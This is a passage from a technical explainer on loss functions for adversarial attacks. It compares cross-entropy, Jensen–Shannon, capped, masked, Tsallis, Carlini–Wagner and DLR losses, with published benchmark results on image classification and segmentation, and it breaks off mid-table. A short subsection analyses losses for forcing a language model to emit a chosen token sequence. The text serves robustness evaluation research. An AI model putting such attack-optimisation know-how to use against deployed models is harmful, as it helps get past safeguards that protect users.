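Since m_i is at least p_i/2, log(p_i/m_i) is at most log 2, and the same holds for q. Each KL term and their average are therefore at most log 2. The divergence reaches this limit, about 0.693, when no class has nonzero probability under both p and q. In the three-class example with p_3 exactly zero, where the reverse KL was infinite, the divergence is 0.22 and its gradient is (−0.13, −0.01, 0.14). The gradient is still zero at the clean image, so this attack also needs a random start.

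An attack can also use the one-hot label e_y as the reference. There is then only one prediction, so let p now stand for the prediction on the perturbed image. The average is (1 + p_y)/2 for the correct class and p_i/2 for the others, which gives

JS = ½ [ log(2/(1 + p_y)) + p_y log(2p_y/(1 + p_y)) + (1 − p_y) log 2 ]

This is 0 at p_y = 1 and log 2 at p_y = 0. Its derivative with respect to p_y is ½ log(p_y/(1 + p_y)), which still diverges as p_y approaches zero, but only logarithmically. Softmax contributes another factor of p_y, so the gradient with respect to the logits is

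∂JS/∂z_i = ½ p_y log((1 + p_y)/p_y) · (p_i − 1[i=y])

The last factor is the cross-entropy gradient. The factor in front of it is about 0.35 when p_y is near 1, 0.27 at p_y = 0.5, 0.023 at 0.01 and 1.2 × 10^−9 at 10^−10. This factor goes to zero as p_y does, because p_y log(1/p_y) goes to zero. The whole gradient therefore vanishes too, as Croce and colleagues prove.

For a single image, this positive factor doesn't change the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a sign step on this loss is identical to a sign step on cross-entropy. The bounded loss also doesn't help when the model classifies an image correctly and confidently, because it shrinks an already tiny gradient by about a factor of three.

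The vanishing gradient at small probabilities is a problem only for targeted attacks, which lower the divergence from the target label and start where p_t is small. At p_t = 10^−9, the gradient on the target's logit is about 10^−8 in size, compared with almost 1 for cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues call this behaviour "completely undesired" in image classification, because confident mistakes produce almost no gradient. But they use the loss to attack segmentation models, which label every pixel separately, because it keeps pixels the attack has already fooled from dominating the gradient.

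## What goes wrong when one attack must fool many outputs or inputs?

Some attacks need one perturbation to cause many errors at once, for example in every pixel label of a street scene or on thousands of different images. The usual loss sums the cross-entropies of all these pixels or images. Those that the model already gets wrong have the most influence on this sum and can stop the attack from causing errors on the rest. This happens even in exact arithmetic, so higher precision doesn't help.

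### Why the fooled items dominate

Each item a contributes its own term to the input gradient of the sum:

∇ₓ Σ_a L_a = Σ_a J_aᵀ(p_a − e_a)

Here J_a is the item's logit Jacobian, p_a its vector of probabilities and e_a its one-hot label. A sign step on a single image discards the factor 1 − p_y, but in a sum this factor weights each item's contribution to the direction. The factor is 0.99 for an item with p_y = 0.01 and 0.1 for one with p_y = 0.9, so it takes about ten items that the model still gets right to balance one that it gets badly wrong.

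Suppose there are two classes, two images A and B, and a perturbation that is a single number r between −1 and 1. The correct class's logit minus the other class's logit is −5 − 4r on image A, which the model already gets wrong, and 2 + 4r on image B.

| r | Lead on A | Loss on A | Lead on B | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1.31 | −2 | 2.13 | 3.44 |
| 0 | −5 | 5.01 | 2 | 0.13 | 5.13 |
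| 1 | −9 | 9.00 | 6 | 0.002 | 9.00 |

The model gets both images wrong at r = −1, but the sum is highest at r = 1, where the model gets only A wrong, as it did before the attack. The gradient at r = 0 also points towards r = 1, because A contributes 3.97 to it and B only −0.48.

The unbounded loss and the uneven gradient are separate problems. With five copies of B instead of one, the sum is highest at r = −1, at 11.9, so the loss now ranks the perturbations correctly. But the gradient at r = 0 is still positive (3.97 − 2.38 = 1.59), so an attack that starts there ends at r = 1, where the sum is 9.0. Bounding the loss therefore helps only if the gradient becomes small soon after an item is fooled.

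### Capping the loss

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a model on most images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, compute one by raising the average cross-entropy over a set of training images. They point out that, in the worst case, a perturbation could maximise this average by driving the loss of a single image to infinity. To prevent this, they replace each image's loss L with

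min(L, β)

The cap β leaves an image's gradient unchanged until its loss exceeds β. The capped loss is then constant, so the image contributes a gradient of exactly zero.

The attack was tested on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A perturbation computed from 5,000 training images lowered Inception-V3's accuracy from 78% to 20.1%. On the older InceptionV1, the attack lowered accuracy to 19.8%, compared with 40.7% for an earlier method based on DeepFool, and took about a twentieth of the time. The two methods use different algorithms, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the cap. In a separate test on Inception-V3, repeated with five random sets of training images, a cap of β = 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap.

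A loss of 9 corresponds to p_y = 0.00012, so this cap removes only the most extreme images. It would change nothing in the example with A and B, because A's loss doesn't reach 9 until r is almost 1.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) uses a much lower threshold of −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The paper describes a "winner-takes-all tendency", in which the perturbation causes very confident mistakes on some images and leaves others correctly classified. With this threshold, image A contributes nothing to the gradient at r = 0, so B alone determines the attack's direction. The attack moves to about r = −0.85, where B's loss also reaches the threshold, and stops with both images fooled.

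A cap can also be too low. With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees that the model is wrong, so a cap of at least log K never removes an image that the model still classifies correctly. This limit is 2.3 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.9 for ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues' cap is above it, but Mummadi and colleagues' threshold is below it even for CIFAR-10. If a CIFAR-10 image has p_y = 0.19 and the other nine classes have 0.09 each, the model is right, but this threshold already excludes the image from the attack.

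A cap below log 2 (about 0.69) removes some images with p_y above 1/2. In the example, a cap of 0.5 would stop the attack once B's p_y fell to 0.61, even though B would still be correctly classified. If every image's loss is above the cap, the whole gradient is zero. An evaluator who counts zeros could mistake this for underflow, but more precise arithmetic would also give zero.

Mummadi and colleagues don't use the threshold in targeted attacks. This choice makes mathematical sense because the items that dominate the sum are the ones the attack has not yet fooled, and a cap would remove them.

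Targeted attacks that raise the target's logit directly have a different problem. The gradient of that loss with respect to the logits is constant, so an image that already has the target label still counts as much as any other. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, stop counting an image once the target's lead over the next class reaches a chosen value. With "sea lion" as the target, this raised the share of images that VGG16 labelled as sea lions from 79.0% to 82.8%. The share rose by 1.5 to 3.8 points on four of the five networks tested and fell by 0.8 points on the fifth.

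### Masking the pixels already fooled

An attack on a segmentation model may have to change more than 100,000 pixel labels with one perturbation. Croce and colleagues remove the pixels that the model already gets wrong. Their masked cross-entropy is

L = 1[prediction is correct] · (−log p_y)

where the first factor is 1 for a correct pixel and 0 otherwise. Unlike a cap, the mask looks at the predicted label, so it never removes a pixel that is still correct.

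The mask has two side effects. First, it lowers the loss when the attack succeeds on a pixel, although the attack is trying to raise the loss. When a pixel's predicted label changes, its p_y is at most 1/2 and its cross-entropy is at least 0.69, but the mask sets its loss to zero. An optimiser that adjusts its step size according to the loss would then adjust it wrongly, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when they compute the gradient. Second, the masked loss does nothing to keep a pixel misclassified. Steps aimed at other pixels can restore its correct label, which returns it to the sum, and the attack can oscillate.

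*Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) uses a softer rule to reduce this risk. It drops a pixel only when the model gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%, so pixels just across the decision boundary still count. On undefended models, this raised the share of misclassified pixels under PGD by up to 62.5 percentage points.

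They also compared their rule with an attack that gives more weight to pixels with a small certified radius, the distance within which a pixel's label provably can't change. On the PSPNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004, the certified-radius weights produced errors on 82.5% of pixels, compared with 99.7% for the 75% rule. Computing the certified radii also made the attack take 1.4 times as long. Maag and Fischer also tried weighting pixels by the entropy of their predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, but dropping confident mistakes generally worked better.

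Two older attacks adjust the pixel weights gradually. SegPGD starts by ignoring wrong pixels, then raises their weight until they count almost as much as correct ones at the end of the attack. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the similarity between the model's output and the true label, so confident mistakes count less.

### Choosing which confidence level counts most

The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true label also gives little weight to confident mistakes, but it offers no way to adjust that weight. Matyasko and colleagues use a loss with an adjustable parameter q, the Tsallis cross-entropy:

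L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

This loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 1 and equals 1 − p_y at q = 0. For any q below 1, it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to p_y is −p_y^(−q), which is p_y^(1−q) times the derivative of cross-entropy. The logit gradient is therefore

p_y^(1−q) · (p − e_y)

With two classes, the length of this gradient is proportional to p_y^(1−q)(1 − p_y). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (1 − q)/p_y = 1/(1 − p_y), so the gradient is longest at

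p_y = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

With more classes, this is the peak of a lower bound on the length, so it is only a guide. The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0 for q = 1. A lower q therefore shifts the attack towards pixels that the model classifies correctly and confidently.

The next table gives the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit for three pixels, assuming the pixel at 0.5 is still classified correctly and the one at 0.01 is misclassified.

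| Loss | p_y = 0.9 | p_y = 0.5 | p_y = 0.01 | Weight at 0.01 relative to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| Cross-entropy, masked or capped at 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.034 | 0.14 | 0.023 | 0.68 |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.35 | 0.099 | 1.0 |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A sign step depends only on the ratios between the weights in a row. Cross-entropy gives the badly wrong pixel ten times the weight of the confident correct one. The Jensen–Shannon loss gives the badly wrong pixel slightly less weight than the confident correct one, and the mask gives it none. No loss in the table gives the pixel at 0.9 more weight than the one at 0.5. That requires a lower q, such as −2, which gives the pixel at 0.9 a weight of 0.073 and the one at 0.5 a weight of 0.063.

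In their TsallisPGD attack, Matyasko and colleagues vary q from −2 at the first step to 1 at the last. The attack first focuses on pixels that the model confidently classifies correctly, and it ends with ordinary cross-entropy. They chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images and used it for every model.

### What changing the loss achieves

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses, using the same optimiser and 300 steps for each. Every attack started with twice the allowed budget and reduced it in stages, a technique from Croce and colleagues. The results below are for an adversarially trained model on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object plus background. The model labels 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images. The figures are the percentages of pixels still labelled correctly after the attack, so lower means a stronger attack.

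| Loss | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

Masking the pixels that are already misclassified lowers accuracy by another 22 points at the largest budget, but does slightly worse than plain cross-entropy at the smallest. Croce and colleagues suggest that this depends on how far the misclassified pixels are from the decision boundary. A large budget pushes them well past it, so the loss can safely exclude them. With a small budget, many stay close to the boundary and can revert to the correct class, so it is better to give them some weight.

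Small differences in the table mean little. Matyasko and colleagues also ran the Tsallis loss with q fixed at 1, which is ordinary cross-entropy, and got 52.4% at the largest budget instead of 53.1%. That difference is about as large as TsallisPGD's 0.8-point lead over the mask. TsallisPGD's advantage is more convincing across all the models and budgets, where it had the lowest or tied for the lowest pixel accuracy in 16 of 21 settings. But the mask did better on one adversarially trained model for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, where it left 2.7% of pixels correct at a budget of 1/255, compared with 4.1% for TsallisPGD.

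The optimiser can matter as much as the loss. In Croce and colleagues' comparison on the same Pascal VOC model, CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct at 12/255, while the masked attack left 31.5%. But their CosPGD used plain PGD, while the masked attack used the adaptive optimiser and the shrinking budget. When Matyasko and colleagues gave CosPGD both, it left 34.6% correct. Most of the 25-point difference therefore probably came from the optimiser.

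The runs with fixed q show the effect of the weights more directly. On the Pascal VOC model, the best of the six q values tried was 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. A likely reason is that small perturbations can't change the most confident pixels, so an attack with a small budget wastes any weight it gives them. The best values were the same on a model for ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes with 150 classes, but the pattern did not hold on Cityscapes.

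Losses that give similar weight to wrong pixels also gave similar results, which suggests that this weight matters more than the exact formula. On Pascal VOC, q = 0.5 left 88.8%, 73.9% and 38.5% of pixels correct at the three budgets, almost the same as with the Jensen–Shannon loss. Setting q = −1 left 89.3%, 73.9% and 31.5% correct, almost the same as with the mask.

### Harder tests of segmentation models

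No loss is best everywhere, so Croce and colleagues combine three in an ensemble called SEA, which keeps the most damaging result. Two are the masked cross-entropy and the Jensen–Shannon loss. The third is a masked cross-entropy that divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that classes covering large areas don't dominate the sum.

The third loss targets a different measure of accuracy, mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU takes the pixels where both the prediction and the true label are that class, divides their number by the number of pixels where at least one is, and averages the results over classes. On the Pascal VOC model at 12/255, the class-balanced loss lowered mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary mask, but left 36.9% of pixels correct, compared with 31.5%. The ensemble left 28.1% of pixels correct and an mIoU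 of 5.5%. It contains no gradient-free attack, so it could still overstate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on each image at a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. Their tests included models from two published defences, DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, which train on half clean and half attacked images. Accuracy fell to almost zero for all of these models. A PSPNet trained with DDC-AT labelled 91.42% of Pascal VOC pixels correctly on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Training only on attacked images gave some robustness but lowered clean accuracy. The same network trained only on SegPGD examples labelled 46.15% of pixels correctly under attack and 79.12% on clean images.

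Their results also show that plain cross-entropy can still be competitive. They ran it with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each input value according to its recent gradients. On a Cityscapes model trained only on SegPGD examples, 200 steps of this attack lowered the mIoU, averaged over images, to 23.1%, while 300 steps lowered it to 25.1% with the Jensen–Shannon loss and 26.2% with the mask. On a similar model trained on PGD examples, plain cross-entropy was the weakest of the three, reaching 20.7%, compared with 17.2% for Jensen–Shannon and 18.1% for the mask. All ten attacks together reached 21.8% on the first model and 15.9% on the second.

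A total over pixels can also hide which objects an attack has removed. Halmosi and colleagues tested a Pascal VOC model from Croce and colleagues and found an mIoU of 32.8% under attack when they pooled the pixels of all images, but 13.2% when they averaged image by image. The model was much more robust on large objects than on small ones, which the attacks often erased completely. The training loss may be partly responsible, since a sum over pixels gives large objects more weight. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in that test set, so overall accuracy can be high even when the objects disappear.

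### Sequences of tokens

A targeted attack on a language model tries to make it produce a chosen sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time. The usual loss is

L = −Σ_t log p_t

where p_t is the probability of the t-th chosen token, given the input and the chosen tokens before it. The product of the p_t is the probability of the whole sequence, so L is its negative logarithm.

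As in a targeted universal attack, the terms furthest from success dominate the sum. Here those terms come from the least likely tokens. Capping each term would remove the ones that still need to change.

The unbounded logarithm matters more when an attack compares the loss of different inputs. Such comparisons are common with text, because an attacker can't change a token by an arbitrarily small amount. Raising one token's probability from 10^−6 to 10^−4 lowers the loss by about 4.6, though the model will still almost never produce that token. Raising another's from 0.01 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about the same amount and makes that token almost certain.

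Whether the sum is a good loss also depends on how the model chooses its output. Suppose one input gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3, and another gives each of them 0.6. The first input has the lower loss, 1.22 against 1.53. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the first input is better, because it produces the target sequence 29% of the time and the second only 22%.

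If the model always picks the most likely token, the second input succeeds every time, while the first fails if some other token has a probability of 0.6 in the third position. A loss that adds up how far each target token's logit falls below the highest logit would rank these two inputs correctly, because it is zero for the second input and positive for the first. If the model samples its tokens instead, the same loss would rank the inputs in the wrong order.

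The sum also weights every position equally, although an early failure matters more when the model always picks the most likely token. Each p_t is conditional on the model having already produced the earlier target tokens. If the model picks a different first token, the later probabilities no longer apply to what it will write, however high they are.

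## What do logit-margin losses fix, and what do they give up?

A logit-margin loss is the difference between two logits. Computing it takes no exponentials or logarithms, and its gradient with respect to the logits can't round to zero. On models with very large logits, attacks that use this loss succeed on many images where cross-entropy attacks fail. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the gain over cross-entropy is small and sometimes negative, because the loss leaves out most of the classes.

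### Two logits and no softmax

Softmax divides every exponential by the same sum S, so log p_i = z_i − log S. Subtracting two log-probabilities cancels log S:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

Let y be the correct class and r the wrong class with the highest logit. An untargeted attack can raise the margin z_r − z_y, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2024) points out that this amounts to raising the cross-entropy of y while lowering that of r.

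The derivative of the margin is +1 for z_r, −1 for z_y and 0 for every other logit. These values are the same at a gap of 20 as at a gap of 20,000, and every number format stores them exactly. By contrast, the cross-entropy gradient at a gap of 20 is about 2 × 10^−9.

The identity log p_r − log p_y = z_r − z_y also helps when a model ends in softmax and the attacker can't access the logits. An attack can compute log p_r − log p_y from the stored probabilities, and backpropagating through the softmax gives gradients of +1 for z_r and −1 for z_y. In float32 this works until the logit gap reaches about 89, where 1/p_r overflows.

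A margin loss can't restore a gradient that an earlier layer has set to zero. It also returns NaN if both logits have overflowed to infinity.

### The Carlini–Wagner loss

The best-known margin loss comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its targeted form, an attack lowers

f = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The inner maximum picks the strongest competitor of the target t. While the target trails this competitor, or leads it by less than κ, lowering f raises z_t and lowers the competitor's logit. Once the lead reaches κ, f stays at −κ and its gradient is exactly zero.

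The gradient of f is deliberately zero once the target's lead exceeds κ. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus c · f, where c is a positive weight. When f has no gradient, only the distance term changes the image, moving it back towards the original, so the attack settles near the smallest change that gives the target a lead of κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main attacks. A larger κ gives images that the model misclassifies more confidently, which helps when the attacker wants to fool a second model.

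κ is measured in logits, so its meaning depends on the model. A lead of 5 makes the target about 148 times as probable as its competitor. On a distilled network whose logits are 100 times larger than usual, a lead of 5 is as easy to reach as a lead of 0.05 on an ordinary one.

PGD usually runs without a distance term, and papers usually write its untargeted loss without a floor, as z_r − z_y. The attack then keeps widening the margin after it has succeeded.

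### Seven objectives on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner chose their loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each candidate, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser in each round. The results in the table use a change of variables that keeps pixels in range. The target is a random wrong label in the average case and the hardest wrong label in the worst case. q is the highest-scoring class other than the target, and softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)).

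| Objective, up to a constant | Average case: mean ℓ2 distortion | Average case: success | Worst case: mean ℓ2 distortion | Worst case: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| max(p_q − p_t, 0) | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| softplus(p_q − p_t) | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| −log p_t | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
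| max(z_q − z_t, 0) | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| softplus(z_q − z_t) | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The distortions are averaged over successful attacks only, so the 2.93 in the second row covers just the easiest 18% of cases and doesn't show that the attack is strong.

In this table, the three losses built on raw probabilities failed on about half of the images. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with changes 25% larger than those of the logit margin in the average case. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but the raw-probability losses are surely worse.

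The cross-entropy row is also hard to interpret. Its printed formula is −loss + 1, and if the loss is the target's cross-entropy, minimizing that formula would make the target less likely. If the minus sign is a mistake, the formula differs from the one in the −log p_t row only by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The two rows should then match, but their distortions are 4.35 and 3.58. Either the cross-entropy row used another loss, such as the cross-entropy of the correct class, or the two programs differed in some other way.

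The objective in the last row also contains a logarithm, since softplus(z_q − z_t) equals −log p_t when there are two classes. Two of the objectives that contain a logarithm therefore came within about 3% of the best average distortion, which makes the experiment strong evidence against raw probabilities but weak evidence against the logarithm.

### Why one weight may not fit the whole attack

In Carlini and Wagner's explanation, the attack leaves the clean image only if a step reduces the weighted loss by more than it increases the distance. This requires the weight c to be larger than 1 divided by the length of the loss gradient at that image. If the gradient then grows quickly, the same c makes the loss term dominate the distance term. The attack moves towards the target in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, and the final perturbation is larger than necessary.

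This fits the raw probability p_t, whose derivative with respect to z_t rises from about 10^−6 when p_t is 10^−6 to 0.25 when p_t is 0.5. If the logits change at a rate of about 1, c must start near 10^6, which is 250,000 times too large by the time the attack reaches the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner found an average c of 10^6 for this objective.

The derivative of the logit margin is the same at the start and end of the attack, so a single value of c can work throughout. In tests with this loss, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but it became less effective.

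They extend the argument to cross-entropy, but it is weaker there because a fixed weight c can still work when the gradient only halves on the way to the boundary. PGD has no c, so the argument doesn't apply to it. In a PGD attack, a margin loss can help only by avoiding underflow or changing the direction of the step.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the margin by 1,000. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends on the logits only in ways that matter for the decision. They divide the margin by another difference of logits. With the logits sorted as z_(1) ≥ z_(2) ≥ z_(3) and so on, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

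DLR = (z_r − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The invariance can be checked by replacing every logit z_i with a·z_i + b, where a > 0. The order of the logits stays the same, b cancels in both differences, and a cancels in the ratio because it multiplies both differences.

Take four classes with logits 5, 2, 0 and −1, of which the first is correct.

| Logits | Computed cross-entropy | Plain margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
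| 5, 2, 0, −1 | 0.057 | −3 | −0.6 |
| The same, times 1,000 | 0 | −3,000 | −0.6 |
| The same, divided by 1,000 | 1.383 | −0.003 | −0.6 |

For a correctly classified image the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is positive once the model is wrong.

The targeted version replaces the rival with the target and changes the denominator:

(z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4)))

If the target is the third-ranked class in the example, this gives −5/5.5 = −0.91. The original denominator would give −5/5 = −1, and the value would stay at −1 as long as the ranking didn't change, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

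The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by N and the third class by D. Differentiating −N/D gives

- 1/D for the runner-up's logit,
- −N/D² for the third class's logit,
- −(D − N)/D² for the correct class's logit.

With logits of 5 for the correct class, 2 for the runner-up and 0 for the third class, the derivatives of the loss are −0.08, 0.2 and −0.12 respectively. The attack therefore puts more weight on lowering the third class than on lowering the correct one, although lowering the third class does not help cause a misclassification. If the runner-up and the third class are tied, the derivative for the correct class is zero. Near the decision boundary, the margin N between the correct class and the runner-up approaches zero, and the gradient direction approaches that of the plain margin loss.

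### Small denominators and few classes

The denominator of the untargeted DLR loss approaches zero when the top three logits are nearly equal. If they are within 0.001 of each other, the derivatives can reach 1,000. Sign steps and steps divided by the gradient's length both discard this magnitude.

An exact three-way tie is worse. If the correct class is one of the three, the loss is 0/0, which gives NaN. Such ties are unlikely in float32, but they do occur in bfloat16, where logits between 4 and 8 are multiples of 1/32. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator prevents the NaN, but the loss is then no longer exactly scale-invariant.

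The loss itself can also become very large. If the top three logits are within 0.001 of each other and the correct class is 5 below them, the DLR loss is at least 5,000. This is harmless when the attack is on a single image that the model already misclassifies, but in a sum over many images, that one term would outweigh the rest.

The untargeted loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted one needs four. With only two classes, any loss that is unchanged by shifting or scaling the logits has zero gradient everywhere except at the decision boundary. A loss unchanged by shifts can depend only on the difference d between the two logits. If it is also unchanged by scaling, it must have the same value at d as at 2d or d/1,000, so it can depend only on the sign of d. The plain margin does not have this problem.

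### How much stronger is the attack?

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 published models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They used Auto-PGD, their version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, and the algorithm checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. Each attack used 100 steps and five random starts.

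The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the untargeted Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Plain margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 85.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Neural level sets | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 67.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% |
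| Mądry and colleagues | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Average of all 43 models | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

About three quarters of the plain margin's lead over cross-entropy comes from three models: the first two in the table and an MNIST model that fell from 23.8% to zero. On Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained model, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses.

DLR's lead over the plain margin is just as concentrated, coming entirely from two models trained with bilateral adversarial training and one trained on interpolated adversarial images. On the other 40 models, the plain margin was stronger by about 0.4 points on average. Croce and Hein favor DLR because its worst failures are less severe. Comparing the best result for each loss on each model, they found the plain margin up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For ℓ2 attacks, they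 found only small differences between the three losses.

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran Auto-PGD with the same losses on 19 CIFAR-10 models and found a similar pattern. The plain margin was stronger than DLR on 16 of them, usually by less than a point. Cross-entropy beat both on four of the models.

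The main exception was a model whose logits all lie close to zero. Its accuracy was 52.33% under attack with cross-entropy, 47.78% with the plain margin and 21.33% with DLR. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss changes too little between steps when the logits are so small. That is plausible for cross-entropy, since an almost flat softmax gives every wrong class nearly the same weight, but it doesn't explain the plain margin's result. Shrinking the logits by a constant factor changes neither the signs of the margin's gradient nor which of two images has the higher margin, so it shouldn't affect Auto-PGD. DLR may do better because its denominator changes the gradient's direction.

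The plain margin beat DLR on the neural-level-sets model even though that model's logit gaps run into the thousands, which supports this reading. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign gains little from scale invariance, unless the logits are so extreme that the gradient overflows or underflows. Scale matters more when an attack weighs the margin against a distance term, compares it with a fixed κ, or sums the margins of several models.

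Cross-entropy keeps one clear advantage over untargeted DLR when attacking defences that add randomness to the model. For these attacks to succeed, the model must misclassify an image in most of the random runs. Croce and Hein found cross-entropy stronger in all nine of their tests on such defences, by up to 5.4 points. They reason that cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps when one misclassification isn't enough.

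### One rival at a time

A margin loss can direct an attack toward a class it cannot reach, even when it could reach another. Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the correct class's logit exceeds class A's by 1 − 0.5δ and class B's by 1.5 + 2δ.

At δ = 0, class A is the runner-up, so the plain margin loss moves δ up to 1. The attack fails because the correct class still leads A by 0.5 there. At δ = −1, class B would have beaten the correct class by 0.5. DLR pushes δ the same wrong way, and more strongly, because moving away from B also enlarges the DLR denominator. Cross-entropy gives some weight to both classes, and B responds four times as strongly to δ, so the cross-entropy gradient points towards −1 and the attack succeeds.

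One simple fix for the margin attack here is to use random starts, because a start below δ = −0.2 makes B the runner-up. Another is to target each wrong class in turn.

The runner-up can also change between steps. This is often harmless in an untargeted attack, since the new runner-up has overtaken the old one on the way to the decision boundary. A targeted attack has to push down every class above the target, so switching between them can waste steps. If lowering class A's logit raises class B's by the same amount, the attack may lower A, then B, then A again, without bringing the target any closer. Cross-entropy pushes both down at once, in proportion to their probabilities. Smaller steps and momentum reduce the alternation.

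The remedy in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is to raise z_t − z_y separately for each wrong class t and keep the best result. Compared with the plain untargeted margin, this raised the share of images broken by 20 steps of PGD from 49.13% to 51.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.55% to 76.52% on CIFAR-100. Some of that gain must come from making many attempts instead of one.

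For a fairer comparison, Croce and Hein gave untargeted DLR five random starts and targeted DLR nine target classes. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better. AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

Trying every class takes a lot of computing time when there are many, but most can be skipped. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues attacked only the three wrong classes with the highest probabilities on the clean image. This kept 99.5% of the successes and took about 3% of the computing time.

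With the target fixed, dividing by other logits weakened the attack on one CIFAR-10 network. The plain difference z_t − z_y broke 5,219 of 10,000 test images, while the targeted DLR loss, which includes the division, broke 5,078. The plain difference broke 143 images that DLR missed, and DLR broke only two that the plain difference missed.

Some attacks also drop the rival logit from the loss. In *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an untargeted transfer attack that lowers only z_y. They chose this loss because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as an attack proceeds, but that happens only in targeted attacks, and theirs is untargeted. Their attack can also lower z_y by lowering all the logits together, without changing the prediction. A margin loss avoids this weakness. Their attack transferred better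 than earlier ones, but it also blended image regions and smoothed the perturbation, so the gain can't be attributed to the loss.

### Margins between probabilities

A margin can also compare probabilities:

L = p_r − p_y

This brings back the softmax, even though the raw-probability losses failed on MNIST. Gao and colleagues also started from this margin, arguing that the best adversarial image is the one with the smallest p_y − p_t, which may not be the one with the smallest p_y. But in their test of rescalings, the softmax version broke 5,172 images, 47 fewer than plain logits, so their final attack uses the logit difference.

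Xie and colleagues kept the probabilities, and their results are better than the saturation problem would suggest. They attacked 29 models from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, with 100 steps of PGD and four losses. Averaging their results for each dataset gives these robust accuracies:

| Dataset | Models | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
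| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
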